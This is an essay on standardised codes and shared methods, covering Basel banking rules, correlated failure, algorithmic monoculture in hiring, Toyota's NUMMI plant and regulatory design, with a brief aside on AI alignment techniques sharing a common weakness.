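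Governments took the World Bank's Doing Business ranking seriously. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, recognised that such indicators have a powerful motivating effect, especially when they rank countries. Campaigners at the Oakland Institute alleged in *A Landmark Victory* (2021) that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors.

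Governments could also improve their scores by putting pressure on the World Bank. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), Bank insiders under pressure from national governments pressed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so. LatestLY reports that top officials had pressed for a higher ranking for China in 2017. The World Bank (2021) paused the report after staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and ended it in September 2021.

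The manipulation doesn't show that the ranking's advice was bad, since a country may well benefit from registering firms faster. The evaluators' conclusions are more relevant to the use of templates. They advised the Bank not to use global indicators of this kind as explicit reform objectives, to combine them with other tools, and to update them regularly as evidence came in. The Bank promised a new approach, and in 2024 it began publishing the result, a series of reports called Business Ready that also assesses how rules work in practice.

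### Bad template or poor execution?

When a copied reform fails, its supporters can always say that the government carried it out badly, and sometimes they are right. *Building State Capability* describes an attempt to test police reforms in Rajasthan, India, with the support of the officer in charge. Police in the treatment group followed several of the officer's orders, including new duty schedules, no more than police in the control group did. Someone who looked only at the results might have concluded that the new schedules didn't work, even though the police hadn't tried them.

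Andrews and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 World Bank projects in which the quality of the Bank's project manager mattered significantly for the outcome. This is evidence against the view that templates alone explain failure. Their best reply is that a reform has to suit the people who will carry it out. Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving a weak organisation tasks it can't handle, after which it fails and loses support. The reply is reasonable, but it can make the argument too easy to win, because if every failure of execution counts against the template, no failure can be blamed on the government.

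A fairer test compares an imported design with a local one that does the same job. Irrigation in Nepal comes closest to this. According to the loan documents for one World Bank project, a valley had no irrigation, but a survey done while the project was delayed found 32 working schemes run by farmers. *Building State Capability* reports that schemes with modern structures at the water source delivered less water to farmers at the far end than farmer-managed schemes without them. The comparison may overstate how well farmer-managed schemes perform, since researchers can study only the local schemes that survived.

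### Where copying has worked

Critics of templates accept that many things can be transferred successfully between countries. Pritchett and colleagues say that everyone should have access to effective low-cost vaccines, and that the tools for stopping hyperinflation are limited in number. Andrews and colleagues call the expansion of roads, schools, sanitation and electricity an unqualified success. They also credit donors with persuading governments to stop rationing foreign currency, a reform that needed little administration.

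By their account, copying runs into trouble when a task requires huge numbers of individual decisions and face-to-face dealings, when staff are tempted to do something else, and when nobody knows in advance which method will work. A school system needs millions of good lessons a day, whereas a central bank can change interest rates with a small staff. This may be why independent central banks have spread fairly successfully. Rodrik thinks they helped to end high inflation in Latin America and elsewhere, but warns that the same rules can become a burden once inflation is no longer the main problem. The Indian textile plants are an exception to this pattern. They gained from standard practices that depended on daily work by managers and staff, but they had consultants on site for months.

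Local solutions are also hard to spread. Pritchett and colleagues concede that few local successes have grown enough to change whole systems. Even Grameen Bank, which lends to the rural poor in Bangladesh, has not fundamentally altered the country's financial system. A ministry that finds a better way to buy textbooks still has to share the method with other ministries, which will probably mean writing it down.

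## Does a common rule make everyone fail together?

If every ministry adopts the same written method, they all share any mistake in it. To illustrate the effect, suppose ten firms each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 0.5 of them will fail each year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, there is a 60% chance that no firm fails in a given year and about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten do. If a single shared cause brings down either all of them or none, those chances become 95% and 5%.

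The link matters when failing together does more harm than failing separately. A hospital that followed the beta-blocker guideline may have harmed its own patients, but it didn't make the drug more dangerous at other hospitals. When one bank fails, others can usually buy its assets and take over its customers, but when all of them fail at once, no bank is left to do this. Suppose one failure does 1 unit of harm, and the failure of all ten together does 30 units instead of 10. The expected harm per year is then 0.5 units if failures are independent and 1.5 if they share one cause. Failing together could also do more harm than failing separately for AI developers whose alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) have a common weakness.

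A common rule could still be worth having if it made each firm safer. If it cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, the expected cost would be 0.3, less than if ten firms each faced an independent 5% risk. In this example, the rule reduces the expected cost if it brings the risk below about 1.7%.

Linked failures also give less warning. Ten independent firms have only a 0.6% chance of having no failures in ten years. With one shared cause, the chance is 60%, although the average number of failures is five in both cases. After a decade without failures, a regulator could wrongly conclude that the common rule was working.

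### What did the Basel rules make cheap?

The Basel Accords are international standards for how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors, issued the first accord in 1988. Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* notes that the accord's opening sentence gave its aim as "international convergence" of supervisory rules. The committee wanted to make international banking more stable and to stop banks in some countries from gaining an advantage through weaker rules.

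Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, explains how the rules worked before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by a risk weight, and needed capital equal to 8% of the result. In simplified form, the weights had these effects:

| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital needed | Amount a bank could hold with $8 of capital |
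|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan | 100% | $8.00 | $100 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 | $200 |
| Highly rated mortgage security | 20% | $1.60 | $500 |
| US Treasury bond | 0% | $0 | No limit |

A mortgage security pays investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. If every asset earned 1% after funding costs, a bank with $8 of capital would make $1 a year by holding $100 of business loans, or $5 by holding $500 of mortgage securities. But a loss of only 1.6% on the securities would wipe out its capital, compared with 8% on the business loans.

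These weights were reasonable when the committee chose them. In the 1980s, banks gave mortgages to people with good credit whose homes were worth much more than the loan, so the mortgages were probably safer than loans to small businesses. Politics mattered too, because influential committee members wanted to support home ownership. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also offering subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, expecting that rising house prices would let these borrowers refinance. Rating agencies gave securities backed by subprime mortgages the same investment-grade ratings as securities backed by safer ones. A bank still needed only $1.60 of capital per $100, even though the risk had risen.

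### Romano's case against harmonised rules

Romano argues that the Basel rules gave banks in many countries the same reason to buy the same assets. The banks financed these purchases with short-term loans, often for one day. When US subprime borrowers began to default, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing the loans. Banks had to sell securities quickly, which pushed down prices and forced other banks to report losses on similar holdings.

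Shared methods of managing risk made this worse. Regulators required or encouraged banks to use value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank might lose on its investments. As prices fell, the models' estimates led banks with similar holdings to sell at the same time.

Romano thinks the crisis might have stayed largely within the US under more varied rules. She was more tentative in a lecture reported by the Global Network for Advanced Management, where she said that "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

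Her main evidence is that banks held more mortgage securities on average than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and that these securities made up a larger share of banks' holdings. She infers that investors without Basel's incentives didn't consider the securities a good investment. The large non-US institutions that failed were also Basel-regulated banks. But banks differ from pension funds in other ways. Some banks created mortgage securities and held them until they found buyers, which would have left them with large holdings even if the risk weights had been neutral.

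The exposure had spread to foreign banks. In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar-funded commercial paper backed by assets such as mortgages, and non-US banks accounted for $412 billion of it. This fits Romano's account, although foreign banks might have bought American mortgage securities simply because the securities paid well and had high ratings.

It is also hard to blame harmonisation for the favourable treatment of highly rated securities. The US was still moving to the second Basel accord when the crisis began, but its regulators had already written a separate rule that let banks use credit ratings to set capital for these securities. Different countries can make the same mistake independently, especially if they rely on the same rating agencies.

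A common capital rule can also leave regulators with no comparison group, just as the POISE researchers would have had none if every patient had taken beta-blockers. Romano suggests comparing banks under the American Volcker rule with banks under Britain's ring-fencing policy, which regulates what banks may do in a different way.

### Departures under review

Romano would keep the Basel framework but let countries depart from it. A country would propose an alternative rule, and other members would review it before it took effect and then monitor the results. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), adds that the other members would disallow a departure if it increased systemic risk, the risk that trouble in the financial system damages the wider economy.

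For example, a country might replace risk weights with a simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every $100 of assets, and a requirement to issue a certain kind of debt. The leverage ratio wouldn't steer every bank towards mortgage securities, but it could steer them towards risk in general, because a safe bond would need as much capital as a risky loan that paid more interest.

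Romano's proposal depends on reviewers recognising increases in systemic risk. Yet she stresses that this risk is hard to measure, and cites a survey that found ten definitions of it and 31 ways to measure it. In 2005, reviewers might well have rejected a country's plan to treat mortgages as riskier, or seen no need for it, since subprime mortgages had worked as expected for years. They could also approve a lax rule because its dangers hadn't yet appeared. Reviewers would probably be better at judging whether a departure was clear and reversible than at predicting its effect on a future crisis.

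Regulators can get better evidence by assigning rules at random. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission randomly chose which stocks to exempt from a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Relaxing the restriction didn't have the harmful effects that company managers had predicted, and the commission changed the rule. A trial of capital rules would be harder to interpret because bank failures are rare and one bank's failure can affect banks in the comparison group.

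### Would banks differ if regulators let them?

Banks may copy each other without any common rule. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) give several reasons in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*. Banks may expect governments to rescue them if many fail at once. Managers are less likely to lose their jobs over a bad result if their competitors do equally badly. And a bank that becomes more like the others doesn't bear the extra risk this creates for them.

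Before the stock market crash of 1987, many institutional investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell after prices fell. A small initial fall led many of them to sell at once, which pushed prices down further. They had adopted similar strategies without an international rule telling them to.

Codes can still make the problem worse. Goodhart and Wagner say that regulation encourages the spread of "best practice" in risk management, and that if every bank ended up with the same system, they would all respond to a shock in the same way. Spreading money across many kinds of loan is normally prudent for a single bank, but if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all suffer the same losses.

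Suppose two banks can make two kinds of loan, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong. If each bank specialises in a different kind, there is a 1% chance that both banks fail. If both banks instead put half their money into each kind, the result depends on how much capital they have. If they have enough to survive losing half their loans, they fail only if both kinds go wrong. The chance that both banks fail is still 1%, but each bank's own chance of failing drops from 10% to 1%. If they have too little capital, both banks fail if either kind goes wrong, which has a 19% chance of happening.

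So banks that invest alike could be safe with enough capital. Goodhart and Wagner object that raising capital requirements discourages banks from taking useful risks, whereas greater diversity can reduce the danger without reducing total risky lending. They propose requiring more capital from banks whose profits or share prices move most closely with the rest of the industry, and less from others. Banks could choose how to differ, as firms can choose how to meet a performance-based rule.

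Goodhart and Wagner would rank each bank against its competitors to keep the charges from rising for everyone during a crisis, when share prices tend to move together. But the average charge would then stay the same even if all the banks became more alike. Each bank would still have a reason to differ from its rivals, although it could do so by making unusually bad loans as well as by finding a sensible speciality. Regulators would need other rules to prevent such lending.

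### How much freedom do countries already have?

The usual argument for an international minimum is that without one, countries would weaken their rules to help their own banks. Walter says in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* that most research assumes strong incentives for such a race to the bottom. If that assumption is right, Romano's departures could produce a variety of weak rules, and banks would gather wherever the rules were weakest.

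But countries have also adopted stricter rules than Basel requires. GlobalCapital's *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?* describes a race to the top among the US, Britain and Switzerland after the crisis. This weakens the claim that governments always compete to be lenient. It also suggests a minimum requirement can leave countries a good deal of freedom, at least after a crisis has made strict rules popular.

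Countries are free to be stricter, but that doesn't make them free to use another method. If a country doubled all the capital requirements in the table, a bank would still need five times as much capital for a business loan as for a mortgage security. The country could add a leverage ratio, as the US did, but it would still have to meet the Basel minimum. Walter reports that assessors are told that exceeding the standard in one area cannot make up for falling short in another. This rule protects the minimum but makes it harder for a country to try a different balance of requirements that might be equally safe.

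In some areas, Basel doesn't set a common method. *Post-crisis reforms in banking* notes that countries agreed on international standards for capital, liquidity and the handling of failed banks, but not for how banks should be structured, which is why Romano can propose comparing the Volcker rule with ring-fencing. The committee's members also already review one another's rules. According to ECB Banking Supervision, authorities needed to align their technical requirements in advance, and their commitment to turn what they had agreed into law came with peer review. Romano would use a similar procedure to approve differences. She adds that regulators can cooperate without identical rules, as securities regulators do through agreements on cross-border work.

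More recent disputes illustrate the risk that greater freedom will weaken protection. In December 2025, Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that Stephen Miran, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had criticised a supplementary leverage ratio and questioned the additional capital that the most important global banks must hold. It was unclear whether US rules would end up incompatible with the third Basel accord. According to the article, supervisors are good at presenting departures as minor variations. A country that does this gains flexibility, but other countries may learn less than they would from an openly declared experiment.

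### Was Basel really to blame for the crisis?

Basel's rules can explain only part of the crisis. Specialised mortgage companies outside the banking system made many of the loans. US politicians of both parties supported wider home ownership, and regulators hesitated to restrict lending that was helping poorer families buy homes. Much of the trouble also began in shadow banking, the firms and markets that borrow short term and lend long term as banks do, but without bank regulation. Romano puts the sector's gross liabilities at about $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks, though the gross figure overstates its net size.

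Some shadow banking may have been a response to capital rules. A bank that sold its loans to investors no longer had to hold capital against them, which gave it a reason to move lending off its books. The size of the shadow banking system therefore doesn't rule out Basel as a cause, but it makes Basel's effect hard to estimate. US regulators could also have raised capital requirements for subprime mortgages on their own, as Romano admits. They chose not to, so it is hard to argue that a lack of international permission stopped them.

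Levinson (2010) argues more modestly in *Faulty Basel* that international agreements did little to protect the world from the crisis. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for Romano's claim that harmonisation turned a domestic crisis into a global one. To establish Romano's claim, researchers would need to estimate what foreign banks would have bought under other rules, and how far the panic would have spread anyway through loans between banks.

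### How can a better ranking lead to worse choices?

A common method can reduce the quality of decisions even without a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared, more accurate ranking from an algorithm. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

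If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it gets its own first choice, unless the other firm has just hired that person. That candidate is often better than the algorithm's second choice, because an independent ranking may correct a mistake in the algorithm's.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. In a version of the model where each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, a firm's average hire is worth:

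| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gets a better hire on average by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 61.8, although they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own rankings.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms where the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and under some assumptions about errors, independent rankings bring no advantage. But the loss would be hard to notice, because each firm can see that the algorithm outperforms its own recruiters, and the loss from sharing it doesn't show up as a sudden failure.

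### How large can the loss be?

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) When each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the firms' total result is always at least half of the best total they could achieve. This holds if, for any two candidates, each ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places everyone else.

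The proof compares the value of the people hired under the best arrangement with the value of those hired when firms choose for themselves. When firms choose for themselves, another firm may hire someone before the firm that would have hired them under the best arrangement. If the people hired first by another firm account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the firms' total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, people worth more than half of the best total are still available when the firms that would have hired them choose. Those firms could get at least that much value on average by switching to the rankings they would use under the best arrangement. Each firm has already chosen what is best for itself and can't gain by switching, so their current hires must be worth at least that much on average.

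Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, but half is still a large possible loss. They show that the loss can approach half in extreme cases, while the examples in the 2021 paper suggest much smaller losses in ordinary ones. The guarantee also weakens if rankings are biased. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to put two people in the wrong order as in the right one, the best possible total could be up to five times what the firms achieve. With no limit on bias, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

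### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find most objections to a shared hiring algorithm weak. Raghavan also co-wrote the paper that described the hiring paradox. A shared algorithm can change who is excluded without excluding more people, despite the common fear that an applicant it ranks low will be unable to find work anywhere. If three people apply for two jobs, one will be left out whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if rankings are random, each person's chance of being left out is one in three either way.

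They take the loss of independent information more seriously, but argue that a single algorithm can avoid it by combining many separate judgments. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, because each decision drew on everything the firms knew. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worse.

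Separate judgments also help less if they contain the same mistakes. Recruiters at different firms tend to overrate attractive applicants, for example, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A country with many banking rules might gain little if they all relied on the same credit ratings.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the strongest objection. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options, always taking the one that looked better on the evidence they had. Separate groups that didn't share results were better than one group that shared everything at generating enough evidence to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds more generally if the process goes on long enough. The result resembles Zollman's. Deliberate experimentation is again a remedy, and so are differences in people's preferences.

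### Do these results apply to shared practices?

Much of the defence of shared algorithms in hiring depends on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person. Even if they agree on who is best, one of them has to try someone else, which produces some variety. But nothing similar stops every hospital from using the same sepsis protocol, or every bank from buying the same kind of security. Hedden and Raghavan found a stronger reason to keep methods separate in the simulation where everyone can choose the same option, which is closer to these cases. They leave medicine to future research.

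Combining judgments works only partly for medical guidelines. A guideline committee can pool evidence from many hospitals, which may be better than leaving each hospital to rely on evidence from its own patients. But the committee can't average two incompatible treatments the way an algorithm averages two scores. It also needs some hospitals to keep using treatments other than the recommended one, or it will get no new results for those treatments.

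In both hiring models, a bad hire at one firm doesn't make a bad hire at another any worse, so the total loss is the sum of the firms' separate losses. The guarantee that firms will achieve at least half of the best possible total is therefore of little use for judging banks, where the main concern is the extra damage from failing at the same time.

The guarantee also assumes that firms can choose among the available rankings and want to hire the best people. A firm that expects the shared ranking to give it poor candidates can use its own. Goodhart and Wagner's bankers may prefer to make the same choices as their competitors, even when they have alternatives, because they expect a rescue if everyone fails. The guarantee also doesn't apply where a law requires one method.

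## Can a code be written so that practice keeps improving?

Defenders of codes attribute many of these problems to how organisations write and revise their codes, and argue that a written method can still change. Their favourite example is Toyota, which prescribes factory work in minute detail and keeps revising the instructions. At its plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker had 55 seconds to install the right front seat of a Camry, following seven tasks in a fixed order. Marks on the floor divided the work area into tenths, so a worker who passed the sixth mark while still on the fourth task knew he was late.

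Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, studied more than 40 plants over four years, some that used Toyota's system and some that didn't. They treat each written method as two hypotheses: the worker can do the job as written, and doing so gives the right result. If a worker falls behind, at least one hypothesis is wrong, and the supervisor has to decide whether to retrain the worker or rewrite the method. At a typical American plant, by contrast, workers could tighten the seat bolts in any order, so if seats later came loose, nobody could tell whether the order mattered.

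Toyota's standards also change. In *Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner and colleagues, 2009), a debate among management scholars, John Paul MacDuffie explains that once a process has a standard, anyone can propose a change to it. The plant compares data from before and after the change, and if the change works better, it becomes the new standard. Anyone can then propose changes to that standard too.

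Toyota can demand strict conformity at any one time because it soon finds out when a standard isn't working. A worker installing seats, for example, sees the result several hundred times a shift. Organisations in March's simulation learned least when everyone conformed quickly, but nobody in that simulation observes reality as the seat installer does.

### The same workers under different rules

The best-known test of the system outside Japan was New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors (GM) in Fremont, California. It opened in 1984 in a GM plant that had closed two years earlier with one of the worst records in the company. About 85% of the workers it hired had worked at the plant under GM, and the same union represented them.

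For *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, Adler (1992) interviewed managers, workers and union officials at NUMMI. The plant that preceded it had employed 82 industrial engineers to design jobs. According to one union official, the foreman ignored the engineer's design and wrote his own, the worker ignored the foreman's, and everybody knew this was happening. NUMMI had no such engineers. Team members timed one another with stopwatches, broke the best performance into parts and looked for ways to improve each part. They then compared the result with the other shift's best method, agreed on one and wrote it down, and everybody had to follow it.

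By 1986 NUMMI used 16.3 hours of hourly workers' labour per car, compared with 24.2 at the old GM plant in 1978, after adjusting for factors such as the car's size and the number of welds. Absenteeism fell from at least 20% to about 3%. The old plant had closed with over 700 unresolved grievances, while workers at NUMMI filed about 30 in the first four years. Bill Borton, who managed the stamping department, said NUMMI could switch to a new line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year in a traditional plant. This is a manager's estimate, but it counts against the claim that detailed codes make organisations slow to adapt.

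Other things had changed too. Toyota had designed the car to be easy to build and was already making it in Japan. The workers had also been through a plant closure, and 40% of those who lost their jobs were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, replied that many other plants had closed without improving afterwards, because their managers hadn't changed their approach. Adler accepts that a single case can't prove a theory. But NUMMI rules out the claim that strict standards always stop workers from suggesting improvements, since more than 85% of its workers took part in the suggestion programme by 1991.

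### Enabling and coercive rules

Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, used NUMMI to explain why studies of formal procedures disagree so much about whether employees like them. They distinguish enabling rules, which help people do their work, from coercive rules, which make reluctant people comply. Four features separate the two:

- **Repair.** People who use an enabling procedure can fix problems themselves, and a breakdown is a reason to improve the procedure. Under a coercive one, any departure is suspect.
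- **Internal transparency.** An enabling procedure comes with the reasons for its steps.
- **Global transparency.** Users can see how their own task fits into the whole process.
- **Flexibility.** The procedure offers guidance and leaves some decisions to the user.

Their example of a coercive code is an ISO 9000-certified firm where engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Nobody explained the reasons for the steps, and workers secretly found ways around them. At another organisation, the product development manual included the best example so far of each document, and design teams competed to get their work into the next edition.

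NUMMI fits the description imperfectly, because a worker there had little freedom during the 55 or 60 seconds of a task, and any flexibility came from revising the standard later. Adler and Borys also support the distinction with selected cases rather than a measure applied to many firms. Calling a rule enabling just because workers like it would be circular, but researchers could test the idea by checking in advance whether a procedure gives reasons and whether its users can change it.

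Some NUMMI workers described the same rules as coercive. Carlos Romero said he would never tell managers that he had seconds to spare, because they would fill them with more work. He had reason to think so, since jobs at the GM plant kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every 60, and the norm at NUMMI was about 57. Bob Silva, a team leader, complained that young workers on the night shift set a pace that older ones couldn't match. By 2009, Adler had concluded that such systems are both enabling and coercive, and that workers stop trusting them when improvements keep making their work harder.

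Trust matters because the code improves only if workers reveal what they know. NUMMI had a no-layoff policy, so a labour-saving suggestion wouldn't put a colleague out of work, but it could still leave the team with less time to rest.

### Why did imitators miss it?

Toyota let hundreds of thousands of executives tour its plants, yet Spear and Bowen found that few manufacturers successfully imitated it. They think visitors mistook the visible tools, such as the cards workers use to request parts, for the system that produced them. GM's investigators had reached a similar view by 1987. Their confidential report, quoted in Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), credited the NUMMI plant's management philosophy rather than its tools and techniques. GM still got much less improvement when it introduced parts of the system at its plant in Van Nuys, California.

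Any factory can install a cord that stops the assembly line, but workers will pull it only if they expect help rather than blame, and managers have to accept the lost output. Silva said that even at NUMMI, group leaders went through a period of restarting the line without asking what was wrong. A copied standard can fail in the same way. Lean Blog's *Toyota's 1992 View* (2026) describes workers ignoring methods from head office or a consultant because they had no part in writing them and can't revise them. The blog's author advises companies on these methods, so he has an interest in the view that tools alone aren't enough.

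Critics also doubt that improving a standard leads to anything radically new. In the 2009 debate, Tushman and Benner cited a study by András Tilcsik of industrial engineers who were randomly assigned to ISO 9000 training. The training made them more efficient but less creative, and the effect lasted three years. MacDuffie answered that Toyota uses the same process for large leaps as for small steps, but with a more ambitious target. David Brunner and Bradley Staats, also in the debate, pointed out that the Prius hybrid car came from deliberate decisions by senior managers, not from workers pulling cords. Toyota's method probably answers the complaint that codes go out of date better than the complaint that they discourage exploration.

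Toyota's approach also risks becoming another single best practice. Adler and Robert Cole compared NUMMI with Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, where small teams built whole cars. A reply in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* objected that Adler and Cole seemed to recognise only one way to organise effective learning in this kind of production.

### Fixing the result or the plan

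A regulator can't closely observe every worker. The firms it oversees may want to hide their problems, and it often learns of harm years later. Regulators have still found several ways to leave room for better methods.

A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets firms choose how to reach it. US limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, for example, let each manufacturer choose its own engine design and exhaust treatment. Methods can compete, and a manufacturer that finds a cheaper one can use it at once. But firms work towards whatever the regulator measures. Regulators treated a laboratory test as evidence of emissions on the road, so Volkswagen was able to pass by installing software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. On the road, its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University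 exposed the problem by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars.

A management-based rule, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied in *Management-Based Regulation*, requires a plan instead, as in American meat inspection. The economist Lori Bennear tested whether such rules reduce pollution. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan to reduce it, but usually did not require them to carry out the plan. Among about 31,000 plants, those under such rules cut their toxic releases by more than the others did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the states chose whether to adopt the rules and the plants reported their own releases.

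The plans can also be worthless. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, members of Congress examined the response plans that five oil companies had filed for the Gulf of Mexico. Four of the plans, including BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. Several listed the same wildlife expert, who had died years before. The government had approved the plans. The rule allowed each company to have a different plan, but they bought nearly identical ones from the same contractor, much as the wineries in Bordeaux hired the same consultants.

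### Letting people depart if they give reasons

Britain's corporate governance code recommends practices such as appointing different people as chair and chief executive. Under the principle of "comply or explain", a listed company may do otherwise if it tells its shareholders why. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer gave both jobs to Stuart Rose and said it needed continuity while it prepared a successor. Some large investors objected, but the company went ahead, and it appointed a separate chief executive in 2010.

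In principle, other companies can use each departure from the code to learn when the standard advice doesn't fit, but many explanations contain very little information. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that more and more complied, while those that didn't often gave a stock explanation. Arcot and Bruno also found that companies with a genuine reason for departing from the code performed better than the rest. This may be because good managers are better at both running companies and explaining themselves. Even so, the finding gives shareholders little reason to treat every departure as a warning sign, though many companies seem to expect them to.

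The approach relies on shareholders to judge the reasons, who have a financial interest in judging well. It would work less well for risks that fall on outsiders. For example, a chemical plant's shareholders might accept an explanation that its neighbours would reject.

### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date shifts the burden of argument from those who want to change a rule to those who want to keep it. Medicine offers some evidence on how soon rules need review. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 clinical guidelines issued by a US federal agency and found that 13 needed updating, seven of them substantially. They estimated that about a tenth of such guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended a review every three years.

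Reviewing a guideline does little good if every hospital has followed it since the last review, because nobody will have new evidence on the alternatives. The people who wrote the guideline may also review it, and can renew it with a few changes of wording.

Automatic expiry has the opposite danger, that a useful rule can disappear through neglect. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew a widely supported programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorist attack. Federal officials lost the power to inspect the plants or to require security plans. A compulsory review avoids this danger if the old rule stays in force until somebody replaces it, but that also removes much of the pressure to decide.

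### Experimentalist governance

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe a more ambitious arrangement called experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and how to measure progress. Local bodies then pursue the goals as they see fit, as long as they report their results and let their peers compare them with the results of bodies using different methods. Everyone periodically revises the goals, measures and procedures based on what they have learned. Romano's proposal for reviewed departures from Basel is similar, and problem-driven iterative adaptation applies some of the same ideas within a single ministry.

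The European Union's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, works roughly this way. It required member states to bring their rivers, lakes and coastal waters to "good status" by 2015, but each state draws up the plans for its own river basins and revises them every six years. Countries measured the health of a river by different plants and animals, so before results could be compared, scientists spent years adjusting national scales until "good" meant much the same in Finland as in Spain.

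The results have been disappointing. In 2018 the European Environment Agency reported that only about 40% of surface waters had reached good ecological status, and many governments had used exemptions to postpone the deadline to 2027. The directive may not be to blame, since pollution from farming is hard to reduce under any rule, and a river fails if it falls short on a single element. But peer review can identify a government that is doing badly without making it improve. Sabel and Zeitlin propose a fallback rule so unattractive that everyone prefers to cooperate, which requires a central body with enough authority to impose it.

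### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand let its whole building industry choose its own methods, with disastrous results. Before the 1990s, council bylaws largely specified how to build a house. The Building Act 1991 introduced a national code that instead specified what a building had to achieve. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and the main structure had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow a published "acceptable solution", which counted as compliance, or persuade an inspector that another design would work as well.

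Many builders took up a fashionable Mediterranean style, with plastered walls and little or no roof overhang. They often fixed the cladding to the frame without a gap, so water that got in through cracks or around windows couldn't drain or dry out. Many of the frames were untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet.

The code gave no numerical limit for "undue dampness", and an inspector can't tell by looking at a new wall whether its frame will stay dry for decades. Councils and private certifiers both did the checking, and the certifiers competed for work from the builders they inspected. A small national agency, the Building Industry Authority, supervised the certifiers. In 2002 a review led by Don Hunn, a former senior civil servant, concluded that the whole system had failed, from design and construction to inspection.

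Builders couldn't learn from experience in time to correct the mistake. If rot takes five years to show and a builder finishes 20 houses a year, he has built 100 before the first owner complains. By then he may have closed his company, as many did, leaving owners and councils to pay. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 each. The number of homes was very uncertain, and the firm gave a range of 22,000 to 89,000.

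Freedom of method was only partly to blame. A revised national standard had allowed untreated pine in house frames, and the Building Industry Authority accepted it as part of an official solution in 1998, so builders who followed that solution could also end up with rotten walls. Many apartment blocks in Vancouver leaked at around the same time, under a more prescriptive code. When New Zealand reformed its system in 2004, it kept the performance-based code but brought back treated timber, began to license builders, made councils prove that they were competent to inspect, and published more detailed solutions that included a drained gap behind riskier cladding.

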